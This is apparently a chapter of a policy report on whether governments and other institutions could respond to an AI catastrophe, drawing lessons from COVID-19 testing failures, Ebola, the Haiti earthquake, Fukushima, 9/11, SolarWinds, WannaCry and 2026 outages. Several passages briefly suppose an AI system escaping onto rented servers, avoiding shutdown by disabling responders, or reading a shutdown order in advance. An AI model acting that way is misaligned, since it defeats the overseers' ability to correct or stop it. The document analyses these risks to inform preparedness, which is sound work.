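The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main American public health agency, had money, experienced scientists and an early start. It began developing a test in mid-January and finished in record time. On 6 February a final quality check suggested that the kit could fail 33 per cent of the time, according to an internal review that NPR obtained. Officials sent the kit to laboratories across the country anyway.

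The laboratories soon found that one of the chemicals in the kit was unreliable. They stopped using the kit, so no patient received a wrong result, but many of them could not test anyone. The faulty chemical was not specific to the new virus, and the test would work without it. HHS's *Summary of the Findings* (2020), a review by the US health department, says the CDC learned of the problem around 8 February and took up to two weeks to recognise this. New supplies began to arrive in late February. The department's watchdog, the HHS Office of Inspector General, examined the CDC's internal controls and recommended written procedures for developing test kits. A later CDC study attributed the problem to a design flaw as well as contamination (BuzzFeed News' *The CDC Blames Contamination And Design Flaws*).

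Scientists working quickly will make mistakes, and this one did so much damage because the United States had no second test. Other laboratories needed permission from the Food and Drug Administration, which authorised no alternative for weeks (Fierce Biotech's *Inspector general finds FDA's early COVID diagnostic policies*). South Korea approved a private company's test on 4 February, the same day the United States authorised the CDC's. It had changed its law after a 2015 outbreak of another coronavirus so that it could approve tests quickly, and it encouraged several companies to make them. A government that relied on one laboratory to identify copies of an escaped AI model would also have no backup if that laboratory made a mistake.

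### A plan for the wrong pandemic

Britain virtually abandoned its 2011 pandemic strategy when Covid-19 arrived. The strategy dealt with influenza, which officials considered the most likely cause of a pandemic. It treated widespread infection as inevitable and concentrated on coping with the sick and the dead.

A separate programme for rarer and deadlier diseases relied on testing, contact tracing and isolation, but only for small outbreaks. COVID-19 killed a much smaller share of the people it infected than SARS had, but spread much further. Britain therefore needed the second programme's methods on the scale of the first. Hallett found no adequate explanation for why nobody had prepared for this.

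Officials described the influenza strategy as "ready for flu, ready for anything". They noted in November 2018 that it needed a "refresh", meaning a minor update, and did so again a year later. The Treasury had no economic plan for a pandemic. George Osborne, a former chancellor, told the inquiry that as far as he knew no western treasury had planned for asking a whole population to stay at home for months.

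The inquiry's experts said it would be unreasonable to expect Britain to be fully prepared for an unknown disease on this scale, and Hallett agrees. But coronaviruses had caused three of the four large outbreaks of dangerous new diseases since 2000, so preparing only for influenza was unwise. Christopher Whitty, England's chief medical officer, thought part of the answer was to have "the building blocks of lots of different capabilities", which officials could combine once they knew what they faced. The same approach would suit AI. A government that had prepared only for the theft of a model's weights might be helpless if a model escaped by itself, whereas the ability to isolate a data centre quickly could be useful in either case.

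A better plan might still have failed, because ministers were slow even when they had good advice. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* concludes that by 13 March 2020 it was clear that Britain had several times more cases than officials had estimated. The government advised social distancing on 16 March and ordered a lockdown on 23 March. The inquiry cites modelling suggesting that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July. That figure is uncertain because nobody knows exactly how people would have behaved, but the reasoning is sound. If infections double every three and a half days, a lockdown delayed by a week begins with four times as many.

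In March the government could partly blame poor information, because it had too few tests to see how far the virus had spread. By September it had clear warnings and far more tests, yet it imposed weak restrictions and had to lock England down again on 5 November. Poor information was therefore only part of the problem. The inquiry also describes a "toxic and chaotic culture" at the centre of government and a cabinet that was often left out of decisions. Ministers did better in 2021, when they delayed reopening to give more people time to get vaccinated.

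The public mostly did as the government asked. The "Stay at Home" message was simple, and the inquiry credits it with maximising compliance in the first lockdown. Later rules were harder to follow, and people often could not tell advice from law. Allegations that ministers and advisers had broken their own rules then undermined confidence in the government, which can reduce compliance.

### Did preparedness scores predict anything?

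The Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first and Britain second in the world for pandemic preparedness on 24 October 2019, weeks before the first known cases of COVID-19 (Yamey and Wenham, *The U.S. and U.K. Were the Two Best Prepared Nations*). The index scores 195 countries from 0 to 100, using public information on areas such as laboratories, emergency plans and hospitals. Hallett thinks rankings like this may have reassured British officials, who should have asked exactly what the country was prepared for.

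Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, tested whether such scores predicted how countries did. They took estimates of infections and deaths in 177 countries up to September 2021 and adjusted them for factors governments can't easily change, such as population age, season and altitude. They then looked for links with 28 other factors, including preparedness scores, health spending, corruption and trust.

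The preparedness scores had no meaningful link with infection rates or the share of infected people who died. But countries where more people trusted the government, and especially those where more people trusted one another, had fewer infections. If the link is causal, raising trust in other people everywhere to at least Denmark's level would have prevented about 40 per cent of infections, and doing the same for trust in government would have prevented about 13 per cent.

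Those are large effects, but the study can't show that trust caused them. Trust between people tends to be low where inequality and corruption are high, so some of the effect may be due to equality or honest government. Bollyky and colleagues say they did not design the study to identify causes. The infection figures are also largely model estimates, such as 988 infections for every 1,000 people in Afghanistan, which nobody could have counted directly.

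Other researchers have defended the index. Rich countries tend to have older populations, which are more vulnerable, and better records, which make their death tolls look worse. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, corrected for both problems in 183 countries by using excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in normal times) and adjusting for age. After the age adjustment, countries that the index rated as better prepared did moderately better. Before it, they had seemed to do slightly worse, although the link was not statistically significant.

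This defence also has weaknesses. The result disappeared when the researchers used estimates of excess deaths from the WHO or The Economist, and some of the researchers work for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps to produce the index. The detailed correlations give little support to the idea that emergency planning explains the result. Adjusted deaths correlated fairly strongly with the general effectiveness of a country's government (−0.60), but hardly at all with its emergency response operations (−0.03) and only weakly with whether it had practised its plans (−0.12).

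The index may therefore mostly measure whether a country is rich and well run. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, found some support for this in 59 countries. Countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but the link weakened when the researchers analyzed advanced and emerging economies separately. With so few countries in each group, they could have missed a modest effect.

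The United States is still hard to explain on any of these accounts. It had the world's highest score, yet 62 countries had lower death rates after the adjustments (GHS Index). Bollyky and colleagues suggest that the scores don't account for poor leadership and dysfunctional politics. An index of readiness for AI emergencies could have the same weakness, because counting hotlines and drills is much easier than predicting whether ministers will act on a warning.

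### Vaccines and wages

Institutions also developed COVID-19 vaccines in record time. Moderna gave the first volunteer its vaccine on 16 March 2020, nine weeks after scientists published the virus's genome. On 2 December Britain became the first country to approve a vaccine that had been through large trials. The previous record, for the mumps vaccine in the 1960s, was about four years. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that COVID-19 vaccines prevented between 14 and 20 million deaths in their first year of use.

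Several institutions had to work well to produce COVID-19 vaccines quickly. Scientists had spent years studying related coronaviruses, governments paid for factories before they knew whether the vaccines worked, and regulators reviewed trial data as it came in. Rich countries then bought most of the early doses, and many poor countries waited months for theirs.

Governments also replaced wages on a scale few had thought possible. On 20 March 2020 Britain promised to pay up to 80 per cent of the wages of employees who had no work to do. The tax office opened the scheme a month later, paid employers within days, and eventually supported 11.7 million jobs. In the United States, the federal government sent money to tens of millions of people within three weeks of Congress approving it. But many state unemployment offices struggled with outdated computers, and some claimants waited weeks for their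 benefits.

Neither the British tax office nor the Treasury had a plan for a lockdown, but employers already told the tax office every payday what each employee earned. The tax office could therefore use its collection system to pay money out. An AI regulator might similarly be able to repurpose the billing systems of cloud companies, which already record who is renting which machines.

All this was much easier because the British government could borrow most of the total cost, which Hallett puts at more than £376 billion. A poorer country with the same tax records could not have made the same promise.

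### Elections, parliaments and courts

South Korea held a parliamentary election on 15 April 2020. Voters wore masks and gloves, officials took their temperatures, and people with a fever used separate booths. Turnout was 66 per cent, the highest in a parliamentary election there since 1992. England postponed its local elections by a year. International IDEA, an organisation that supports democracy, counted about 80 countries and territories that postponed at least one election in the first two years of the pandemic, and about 160 that went ahead with at least one.

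Most election postponements did little lasting harm, but Ethiopia's contributed to a war. The federal government put off the election due in August 2020 and extended its own term. The leaders of the Tigray region called this unconstitutional and held their own vote in September. Each side then regarded the other as illegitimate, and in November they went to war. They had been rivals for years, so the postponement was not the only cause.

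Britain's House of Commons adapted quickly to the pandemic. Within a month of Britain's first lockdown, members were questioning ministers by video, and in May 2020 they held their first remote vote. Ukraine's parliament never adopted a similar arrangement after Russia's 2022 invasion, even though the threat of missiles gave its members a much stronger reason to stay apart. Britain's government also kept working when Boris Johnson, the prime minister, went into intensive care in April 2020 and the foreign secretary stood in for him.

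Courts coped less well with the pandemic. England and Wales stopped holding new jury trials for about two months, then held fewer of them because of social distancing. The Crown Court, which tries serious crimes, had about 41,000 cases waiting in March 2020 and about 61,000 in June 2021. The backlog was above 75,000 by 2025, though a barristers' strike and a shortage of lawyers and judges had added to it. A court system can therefore survive an emergency and still take years to recover. Such delays would be a serious problem for Weil's proposal on punitive damages, which depends on courts deciding cases reasonably soon.

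Some governments abused their emergency powers. In March 2020 Hungary's parliament passed a law letting Viktor Orbán's government rule by decree with no fixed end date. Parliament repealed the law in June, but also made it easier for the government to declare similar emergencies in future. The V-Dem Institute, which tracks democracy around the world, found major violations of democratic standards in nine democracies and moderate ones in 23 during the first year of the pandemic, while most democracies avoided both.

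Courts sometimes corrected governments afterwards. In August 2020 New Zealand's High Court ruled that the first nine days of the country's stay-at-home order had been unlawful, although it accepted that the order was necessary. This is more encouraging than the British and American wartime cases, but the ruling came well after the lockdown had ended. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommends more parliamentary scrutiny of emergency powers, including time limits and regular reports on how ministers use them.

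### Liberia in 2014

Liberia had about 50 doctors for more than four million people when Ebola arrived from Guinea in March 2014. The virus spreads through contact with the sick and the dead, so it was especially dangerous to anyone who tried to help. During the epidemic, it infected more than 370 Liberian health workers and killed about half of them. Hospitals closed, and treatment centres in the capital, Monrovia, turned dying people away.

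Liberia's government began to lose control in August 2014, during the Ebola epidemic. It sent soldiers and police to seal off West Point, a slum in Monrovia with tens of thousands of inhabitants. When residents tried to break out, soldiers opened fire, and a 15-year-old boy died. The government lifted the quarantine after ten days. In September, President Ellen Johnson Sirleaf dismissed ten senior officials who had gone abroad and ignored an order to return. The same month, the defence minister told the UN Security Council that the country faced "a serious threat to its national existence".

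The CDC estimated in September 2014 that Liberia and Sierra Leone could have up to 1.4 million Ebola cases by late January if nothing changed. The epidemic caused about 28,600 recorded cases and 11,300 deaths across all the countries it reached. The United States sent almost 3,000 troops, who built 11 treatment centres in Liberia. New infections there were already falling when most of the centres opened, and they treated only 28 Ebola patients. Other foreign help, including laboratories, money and medical charities, arrived sooner and did more good.

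Liberians also changed how they cared for the sick and buried the dead. Bollyky and colleagues describe how community youth leaders, pastors and imams learned to visit households daily to look for new cases. People who had fought soldiers at a barricade in August might still have cooperated with neighbours in October. Bollyky and colleagues also cite surveys in which Liberians who trusted the government were more likely to follow its advice.

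Liberia's government survived Ebola, but it owed a lot to people outside the government, both in Monrovia and in countries that the disease had barely touched. Albania also had outside help in 1997.

### A treaty without its annex

Sirleaf later led the Independent Panel with Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand. They had hoped to make COVID-19 the last pandemic to cause such devastation, but The Independent Panel's *No time to gamble* (2024) concluded that the world was changing too slowly for that. Countries have since agreed on some reforms. Amended health rules, in force since September 2025, let the WHO declare a "pandemic emergency", a level above its existing alarm. The higher level might help, but governments waited in February 2020 even though the WHO had already raised the existing alarm.

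The larger reform is the Pandemic Agreement, a treaty that the WHO's members adopted on 20 May 2025. They left the hardest question to an annex, which is meant to settle how countries share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens, and who gets the vaccines and drugs that companies develop from them. Countries can't sign the treaty until they finish the annex, and 60 of them must then ratify the treaty before it takes effect.

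African governments insist that sharing pathogens must be tied to sharing the products made from them. Under their proposal, samples and data would stay with countries or regions, and manufacturers would have to sign a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO before using them (Cullinan, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, 2026). One objection is that manufacturers may get the genetic sequences anyway. Pakistan's delegate replied that countries will share faster if they can see what they get in return. After their ninth formal meeting, in November 2026, negotiators were aiming to finish by May 2027, more than seven years after the outbreak in Wuhan (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

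Even a completed treaty would not let the WHO order a lockdown or close a border, so it would do little about the lack of enforcement powers that Chatham House blames for part of the failure in 2020. The WHO also has less money than it did in 2020. On 20 January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States, the WHO's largest funder, to withdraw, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. The organisation cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth. The United States had to give 12 months' notice before leaving, the same period that Scher and colleagues propose for their treaty on superintelligence. The notice period gave the WHO time to plan its cuts but did not change the American decision.

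## What happens when a disaster strikes the responders?

When a disaster disables the people who should respond to it, others usually take over within hours or days. Many of them have no role in the official plan, and the most useful tend to come from places the disaster did not reach.

Most of the institutions that coped well with financial crises and pandemics were never disabled themselves. The Fed's offices stayed open throughout 2008, and COVID-19 left Britain's ministries and networks intact. In the five cases below, an earthquake, a nuclear accident, a terrorist attack and two cyberattacks hit the responders themselves. These cases were chosen because something went wrong, so they show how responders fail and recover, but not how often they fail.

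### Haiti loses its ministries and the UN's leaders

The earthquake of 12 January 2010 lasted 43 seconds and killed more than 200,000 people in and around Port-au-Prince, Haiti's capital. *Analysis of the International and US Response to the Haiti Earthquake* (Kirsch, Sauer and Guha Sapir, 2012) reports that it destroyed the parliament, the supreme court, 14 of the 16 ministry buildings and the national emergency operations centre. Haiti had no army, so the obvious backup was a UN peacekeeping mission of about 9,000 soldiers and police, but its headquarters collapsed too. The UN Office of Internal Oversight Services (2012), in its *Programme evaluation* of the mission, counts 102 casualties, including the most senior leaders.

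At first, ordinary Haitians did most of the rescuing. GPPi (2010), a German research institute that helped evaluate the response for the UN and other aid agencies, found that neighbours and strangers saved thousands of lives, though night was falling and the power was out. By comparison, 67 foreign search teams pulled 136 people out alive. But many of the injured bled to death because few Haitians knew first aid.

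American soldiers arrived within 24 hours and took control of the airspace because the airport's control tower was not working. Aid groups complained about which flights were let in first, but most agreed that the soldiers had prevented accidents. The United States eventually committed 22,000 troops, and Kirsch and colleagues conclude that its government and military largely filled the gap in leadership.

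Haiti's president and prime minister had survived, and within two weeks the prime minister was sitting with UN officials and ambassadors on a committee that set policy for the relief effort. The American embassy gave the two leaders transport and communications. The World Bank took over the government's payroll to encourage civil servants to return to work. Haiti's government kept its legal authority but relied on outside help for much of what it needed to exercise that authority.

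The UN quickly replaced its dead leaders with people from New York and other missions, but their knowledge was harder to replace. In 2009 the mission had agreed to provide military support to the UN's aid agencies after a major natural disaster. According to GPPi, the mission hesitated to help because it thought relief work was outside its mandate. GPPi says it made its transport and equipment available only after the Security Council changed the mandate on 19 January. The evaluators suspect that the new managers had never heard of the agreement. The UN Office of Internal Oversight Services says instead that the mission provided transport and security immediately. But that office was judging another part of its own organization almost two years later, while GPPi's team was in Haiti within four months.

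Haitian and UN emergency plans covered cyclones and floods, which were more common, and neglected earthquakes. Experts had planned to release their first public information about earthquakes on the day the earthquake struck. Still, preparing for cyclones helped. Aid agencies had stored supplies in Jacmel, a town on the south coast, for the 2009 cyclone season, and began handing them out the day after the earthquake. In the capital, much of the food was in damaged warehouses.

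Haiti's national water authority did especially well. It hosted the meetings that coordinated the water supply, and lorries began delivering water on 13 January. A month later, more than 900,000 people were each getting about five litres a day. GPPi credits good local leadership, along with donors who let the authority spend money from its other programmes on the emergency.

### An emergency centre too close to the accident

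Japan had built an emergency centre about five kilometres from the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant so that national and town officials and the plant's owner, TEPCO, could manage an accident together. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused an accident at the plant, and the earthquake cut off the centre's electricity. The government's Investigation Committee found that the centre's emergency generators started, but the shaking had broken the pump that supplied their fuel.

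Power returned at about 1 am. By noon on 12 March, only satellite links still worked, and staff had three usable satellite phones. They could not see data from the reactors or forecasts of where radiation would spread. Their maps covered only the area within ten kilometres of the nuclear plants, so when the government extended the evacuation to 20 kilometres, they could not say exactly where the boundary ran. Six nearby towns were supposed to send people to the centre, but five were too busy with tsunami damage and their own evacuations.

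The centre also had no filters to keep out radioactive particles. A government ministry had pointed out this kind of weakness two years earlier, but the nuclear regulator, NISA, did not install filters, partly because it expected the concrete walls to give enough protection and any radioactive cloud to pass quickly. By the morning of 15 March, radiation inside the centre was high enough to give a person a typical year's dose of natural radiation in a day or less.

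The official backup site was a government building in Minamisoma, to the north. But other officials were already using it to respond to the tsunami, and radiation was rising there too. The staff didn't have a working centre until 15 March, four days after the tsunami, when they moved to the prefectural government's offices in Fukushima city, about 60 kilometres from the plant.

The staff also could not legally give orders to local governments unless the prime minister delegated some of his powers to the head of the centre. Officials practised this step in their annual drills. On 11 March NISA emailed a draft notice of delegation to the prime minister's office, but nobody raised it at the first emergency meeting and nobody ever issued it. The staff asked about it several times without getting a clear answer, then decided to act as if the delegation had happened and made evacuation decisions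 on that basis. If the law had transferred the powers automatically when an emergency began, the staff would have had legal authority for those decisions.

Some of the confusion came from Tokyo. On 12 March a TEPCO executive told the plant's manager, Masao Yoshida, to stop pumping seawater into an overheating reactor because the prime minister's office had not approved it. Yoshida pretended to obey and kept pumping. On 15 March the prime minister, Naoto Kan, set up a joint headquarters at TEPCO's offices in Tokyo, where officials could use the company's video link to the plant. Several people involved said communication then improved.

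*The Logistics of Responding to a Nuclear Emergency* (Kobayashi, 2026) calls the Fukushima Daiichi accident "a defeat of logistics" and contrasts it with the successful responses at the Onagawa and Fukushima Daini nuclear plants. The comparison is useful but a little unfair to Daiichi, because the other two plants each still had a power line from outside.

### A captured regulator

Japan's parliament set up the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission, which concluded that the nuclear industry had captured its regulators. NISA, the nuclear safety regulator, was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. According to the commission, both NISA and TEPCO, the plant's operator, had known since 2006 that a large tsunami could cut off all electricity at the plant. In the early 1990s, regulators had asked power companies to supply reasons why they need not prepare for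 a long power cut.

The emergency centre's staff needed four days to find another building. Japan replaced NISA with a more independent regulator in September 2012, 18 months after the accident. If a government discovered during an AI crisis that its regulator was captured, it would have little chance of building a new one in time.

### New York's emergency centre

New York City's emergency operations centre opened in 1999 on the 23rd floor of 7 World Trade Center. The city had also considered a site in Brooklyn, according to doc.surf's *New York City Emergency Management*. The choice was questionable even then, because terrorists had bombed the World Trade Center in 1993. The 9/11 Commission noted that the city had no backup site. Staff left the centre at about 9.30 on the morning of 11 September 2001, and the building collapsed that afternoon.

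Officials worked from the police academy before moving to Pier 92, a ship terminal on the Hudson River. They chose it because they had planned to hold a bioterrorism exercise there on 12 September, so much of the equipment was already in place. Mayor Rudolph Giuliani told the 9/11 Commission that the new centre was ready within three days and more than twice as big as the old one. The timing of the exercise was lucky, but a city that often holds large exercises is more likely to have equipment in place when a disaster strikes.

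Some of the most effective responders on 11 September 2001 acted without waiting for a command centre. Ferries, tugs and private boats began evacuating people from lower Manhattan, and the Coast Guard then called for every available boat to join them. They carried several hundred thousand people to safety in about nine hours. The captains could see the smoke and the crowds at the waterfront, and they already knew how to move passengers. If an AI model escaped and ran on rented servers, bystanders would see much less of the problem and be less likely to know how to help.

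### Intruders inside the security agencies

The SolarWinds attack left officials unable to trust their own computers, though it did no physical damage. Hackers broke into SolarWinds, a Texas software company, as early as January 2019 (Potomac Officers Club's *GAO Reports on Federal Agencies' Response to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange Breaches*). The United States later blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hackers hid malicious code in an update that about 18,000 customers downloaded in 2020, then used it to get into about 100 companies and nine federal agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security, which is responsible for protecting civilian government networks. FireEye, a private security firm, discovered the attack that December while investigating a breach of its own network.

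The government then moved fairly fast. On 13 December the federal cybersecurity agency, which is part of Homeland Security, told other agencies how to protect themselves, and three days later the White House activated a group to coordinate the response (GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response*). But the Associated Press later reported that the hackers had got into the email accounts of the acting Secretary of Homeland Security and staff responsible for hunting foreign hackers. Senior officials switched to freshly wiped phones and the messaging app Signal.

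The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would let the same Secretary order an AI system's shutdown through the same cybersecurity agency. A hostile AI system with the Russian hackers' access might read a draft of the order before anyone sent it. The hackers were spies who wanted to stay hidden, so the agencies could keep working. An attacker who wanted to cause chaos could have deleted files or sent false instructions from real accounts.

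Officials cited in SC Magazine's *Statutory restrictions hindered federal response to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange* said companies helped the government quickly work out how far the hackers had spread. Yet 19 agencies did not report the attack as a "major incident", and 16 of them gave no further explanation. Officials kept the coordination group going until April 2021, when the White House's *Statement by Deputy National Security Advisor for Cyber and Emerging Technology* (2021) announced a return to ordinary procedures. The statement also listed bringing in private companies as an innovation to use again.

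### WannaCry and the hospitals

England's health service had a plan for cyberattacks when the WannaCry ransomware struck on Friday 12 May 2017, but the health department had never tested it with local hospitals. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) found that the attack began in the morning, NHS England declared a major incident at 4 pm, and central coordination started at 6.45 pm. Until then, the trusts that run hospitals largely had to decide for themselves what to do. Some reported the attack to NHS England or its technology agency, while others called the local police.

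The WannaCry ransomware affected at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts. It locked 34 of them out of their devices. The other 46 reported no infection but were still disrupted, for instance because they had switched off email and other systems as a precaution. This was reasonable, but it cut them off from national officials who might have advised them. Anyone who disconnects networks to contain an AI system will face the same problem.

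Managers used telephones instead, and hospital staff shared information over WhatsApp on their own mobiles. NHS England's IT team had no on-call rota, but its members came in anyway. Of the 25 infected trusts that ran acute hospitals, 20 kept treating emergency patients all weekend and five sent some patients to other hospitals.

Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the spread, worked for a private security company. He bought the domain name to track the infections and did not know that it would act as an off switch. This was lucky for the health service, whose own precautions were poor. Inspectors had examined the cybersecurity of 88 trusts before the attack, and all had failed.

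### What if the neighbours had been in trouble too?

The table compares what replaced the failed institutions, with a rough judgement of whether the same help would have been available in a wider disaster.

| Case | Conditions that failed | What replaced the institution | How long it took | If the disaster had hit every neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiti | Continuity, information and capacity | American troops, new UN leaders and a joint committee | A day for the first troops, up to two weeks for the committee | Very little outside help |
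| Fukushima's emergency centre | Information and capacity | Offices in Fukushima city and Tokyo | Four days | Both offices might have been unusable |
| Japan's nuclear regulator | Integrity | A new regulator | 18 months | Probably even slower |
| New York's emergency centre | Information and capacity | The police academy, then Pier 92 | Three days for Pier 92 | No pier, and fewer boats |
| SolarWinds | Information and integrity | Wiped phones, private firms and a coordination group | Days after discovery, but months after the break-ins | Some help, because FireEye was a victim too |
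| WannaCry | Information | Phones, WhatsApp and a private researcher | Hours | Phones, but nowhere to send patients |

Outside help contributed the most to the response in Haiti, and a wider disaster would have disrupted that help the most. The Dominican Republic opened a supply route across the border, and 26 countries sent military help. Japan came closer than most people realised to losing its outside help. In late March 2011, the head of its Atomic Energy Commission described a worst case in which people up to 250 kilometres from the Fukushima plant might have to leave. That area included Tokyo and the joint headquarters.

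Even plentiful help needs someone to direct it. More than 400 organisations came to the UN's health meetings in Haiti, where 15 to 20 would be normal. Some other coordination meetings were in English, which shut out local officials. An AI regulator that had lost its leaders might likewise receive offers from hundreds of engineers and be unable to tell whom to trust with its systems.

A spare site has to be out of the disaster's reach, and nobody else can need it at the same time. Minamisoma met neither condition. Wilkinson and colleagues propose concentrating technical authority in AI safety institutes. This would help settle who leads, which was unclear in England in 2017, but it would also make losing one institute more serious. Each institute would need a second office in another city, with its own network and staff who already had copies of every agreement.

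People who act without orders are the replacement most likely to survive a wider disaster, because they are already on the scene. Haitians dug out their neighbours with no help from abroad, and the country's civil protection agency started work the next day although nobody had formally activated the national emergency centre. But these people still need tools and knowledge, as the deaths from bleeding showed. They can also be wrong. Yoshida's disobedience is famous partly because he was right about the seawater, and a case where someone ignored an order and made a reactor worse would be cited much less often.

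## Would an AI catastrophe spare the institutions meant to respond?

An AI catastrophe would probably spare most of the institutions meant to respond to it if it began as an accident or an ordinary crime, but might not if it began as an attempt by people or an AI system to take power. If faulty software makes a chemical plant leak, the environment ministry can still send inspectors. But people staging a coup, or an AI system avoiding shutdown, would have a reason to disable anyone who could stop them.

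There are five main reasons to doubt that institutions would keep working during an AI catastrophe. The catastrophe could move too fast for them, be aimed at them, or knock out suppliers they all share. It could also involve deceiving or persuading officials, and some officials might be behind it.

### Less time than a weekend

American officials had from Friday to Monday to deal with Lehman Brothers, and British ministers had weeks to act on warnings about COVID-19. An attack that uses AI might leave much less time. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that attackers can now find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. A week after that warning, the NCSC announced that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test from Britain's AI Security Institute,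 which contained no planted flaw. The NCSC wants organisations to install security updates within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), but Services Australia took 36 hours just to find OpenAI's email.

Even specialists can be slow to see a trend. As of 3 November 2026, experts had not yet seen attacks rise in line with the number of flaws AI was uncovering, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later the NCSC said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. The two statements may describe slightly different things, because most of the AI-assisted attacks exploited old weaknesses. But the public heard about the rise roughly two months after it began.

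Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give the best reason to expect more time than this. They think AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but that how fast it has effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change. For example, even if an AI system could run a hospital's wards, the hospital would still have to test it, train staff and settle who was liable for mistakes.

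This is a good argument about how AI will spread through the economy, but a weaker one about attacks, because an attacker doesn't need the victim to adopt anything. If organisations change slowly, responders will also be slow to improve their defences. Although Kapoor and colleagues expect slow change, they want institutions to reform, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

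Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Breaking into a computer is fairly easy to check, since the intruder either gets in or doesn't, while running a captured country is extremely open-ended. If they are right, AI could become good at disabling institutions long before it could replace them.

### Attacks on the responders

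An attacker can deliberately target ministries like those that the earthquake in Haiti destroyed by chance. In 2026 intruders repeatedly targeted American agencies that would probably help to investigate an AI attack. The FBI disclosed in March that it was investigating suspicious activity on a system with sensitive information about surveillance. In September it was investigating a hack of its jobs website. By November it was investigating an apparent hack of the national database that police use to check for fugitives, missing people and stolen property, according to ABC News' *FBI investigating apparent hack of a key criminal justice information database* (2026).

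A few days later, *An unclassified CIA system was breached in a cyberattack, AP source says* (Cooper, 2026) reported an intrusion at the CIA. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence used the same network, according to a New York Times report cited in *CIA hacked in cybersecurity breech* (Backus and Miller, 2026). Jay Clayton, who runs that office, also leads the White House's AI task force.

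These cases show that responders are attractive targets, but not that anyone can disable them. The CIA system handled mostly public information, and news reports don't connect the CIA or FBI intrusions with AI. AI's role is clearer in Europe, where attackers reportedly used an AI hacking tool called Artex to compromise the European Commission in October.

Most intruders want to steal secrets or money, and a spy who disables a ministry loses a source. The Russian hackers behind SolarWinds stayed hidden for this reason. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will probably make hostile actors faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals. This is reassuring about today's criminals and spies, but less so about a government at war or an AI system that people are trying to switch off.

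Defenders can use AI too. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said it was letting people find and fix flaws faster than ever, and developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand in one month. The AI attack tools are also easy to detect for now. The NCSC says that ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly everything it has seen.

However, Dave Chismon, a senior official at the agency, thinks attackers will benefit more in the short term because defenders can't yet use AI as freely (Martin 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). One likely reason is that mistakes are more serious for defenders. An attacker whose AI agent fails to break into one hospital can try another, but if a hospital's own agent mistakes a busy evening for an attack and disconnects the intensive care unit, patients may die.

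Defenders might gain more than attackers in the long run, since attackers can't use a flaw that everyone has fixed. But the NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years (NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026)), and installing so many fixes in a hurry can itself cause problems.

### The outages of November 2026

Several large organisations lost important systems within a week in November 2026. The table gives the explanations that Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) collected in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*.

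| Date | Organisation | What stopped working | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | Email, Teams and the AI assistant Copilot, worldwide | A hidden defect in a network fix that Microsoft began installing in the summer |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | Flights across the United States, for more than four hours | A malfunction in its network |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Some payments | A software bug |
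| 17 November | Apple | Apple Music, the App Store and customer support | An internal update |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | An internal network for classified messages | Scheduled maintenance |

The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were connected or caused by an attack. Clayton added that they came largely from the rush to fix systems before hackers with AI could exploit them. If he is right, the outages had a common cause, even though nobody planned them. The strongest evidence comes from the NSA, where, Clayton said, some systems did not come back up after staff installed fixes for PHP, a programming language used for websites. The explanations for the other outages don't clearly support him, and Microsoft said its outage had nothing to do with AI.

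The Microsoft case is the most relevant to emergency plans because a single defect interrupted email and video calls for organisations around the world. A regulator, an AI company and a cloud provider might all rely on those services to coordinate a shutdown. They might also rely on the same AI model. If officials use a model to sort incident reports and find infected machines, shutting it down would disable part of their response.

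Even more institutions may share a dependence on cryptography. OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government about weaknesses their research had found. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, the companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and that they had restricted access to the findings. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use led American officials to urge a faster switch to newer methods, though the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

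Digital signatures, which rely on cryptography, let a data centre check that an order is genuine. If an attacker could forge them, the government's main computer system and its backup might both send convincing false orders, even if they were in different cities and had different suppliers. But the disclosure is also a good example of institutions working, because the companies warned the government before any known attack. That was a much better response than OpenAI's in the Medicare case.

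Relying on a few suppliers also has advantages. A government can contact five cloud companies much faster than 5,000 small ones, and a large company can fix a flaw once for all its customers. Ukraine's ministries kept their data partly because they could move it to American cloud companies. The November outages show that shared systems can fail, but they are weaker evidence that such failures would be catastrophic, since none of them brought down a government or even closed an agency.

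### Why shared causes matter so much

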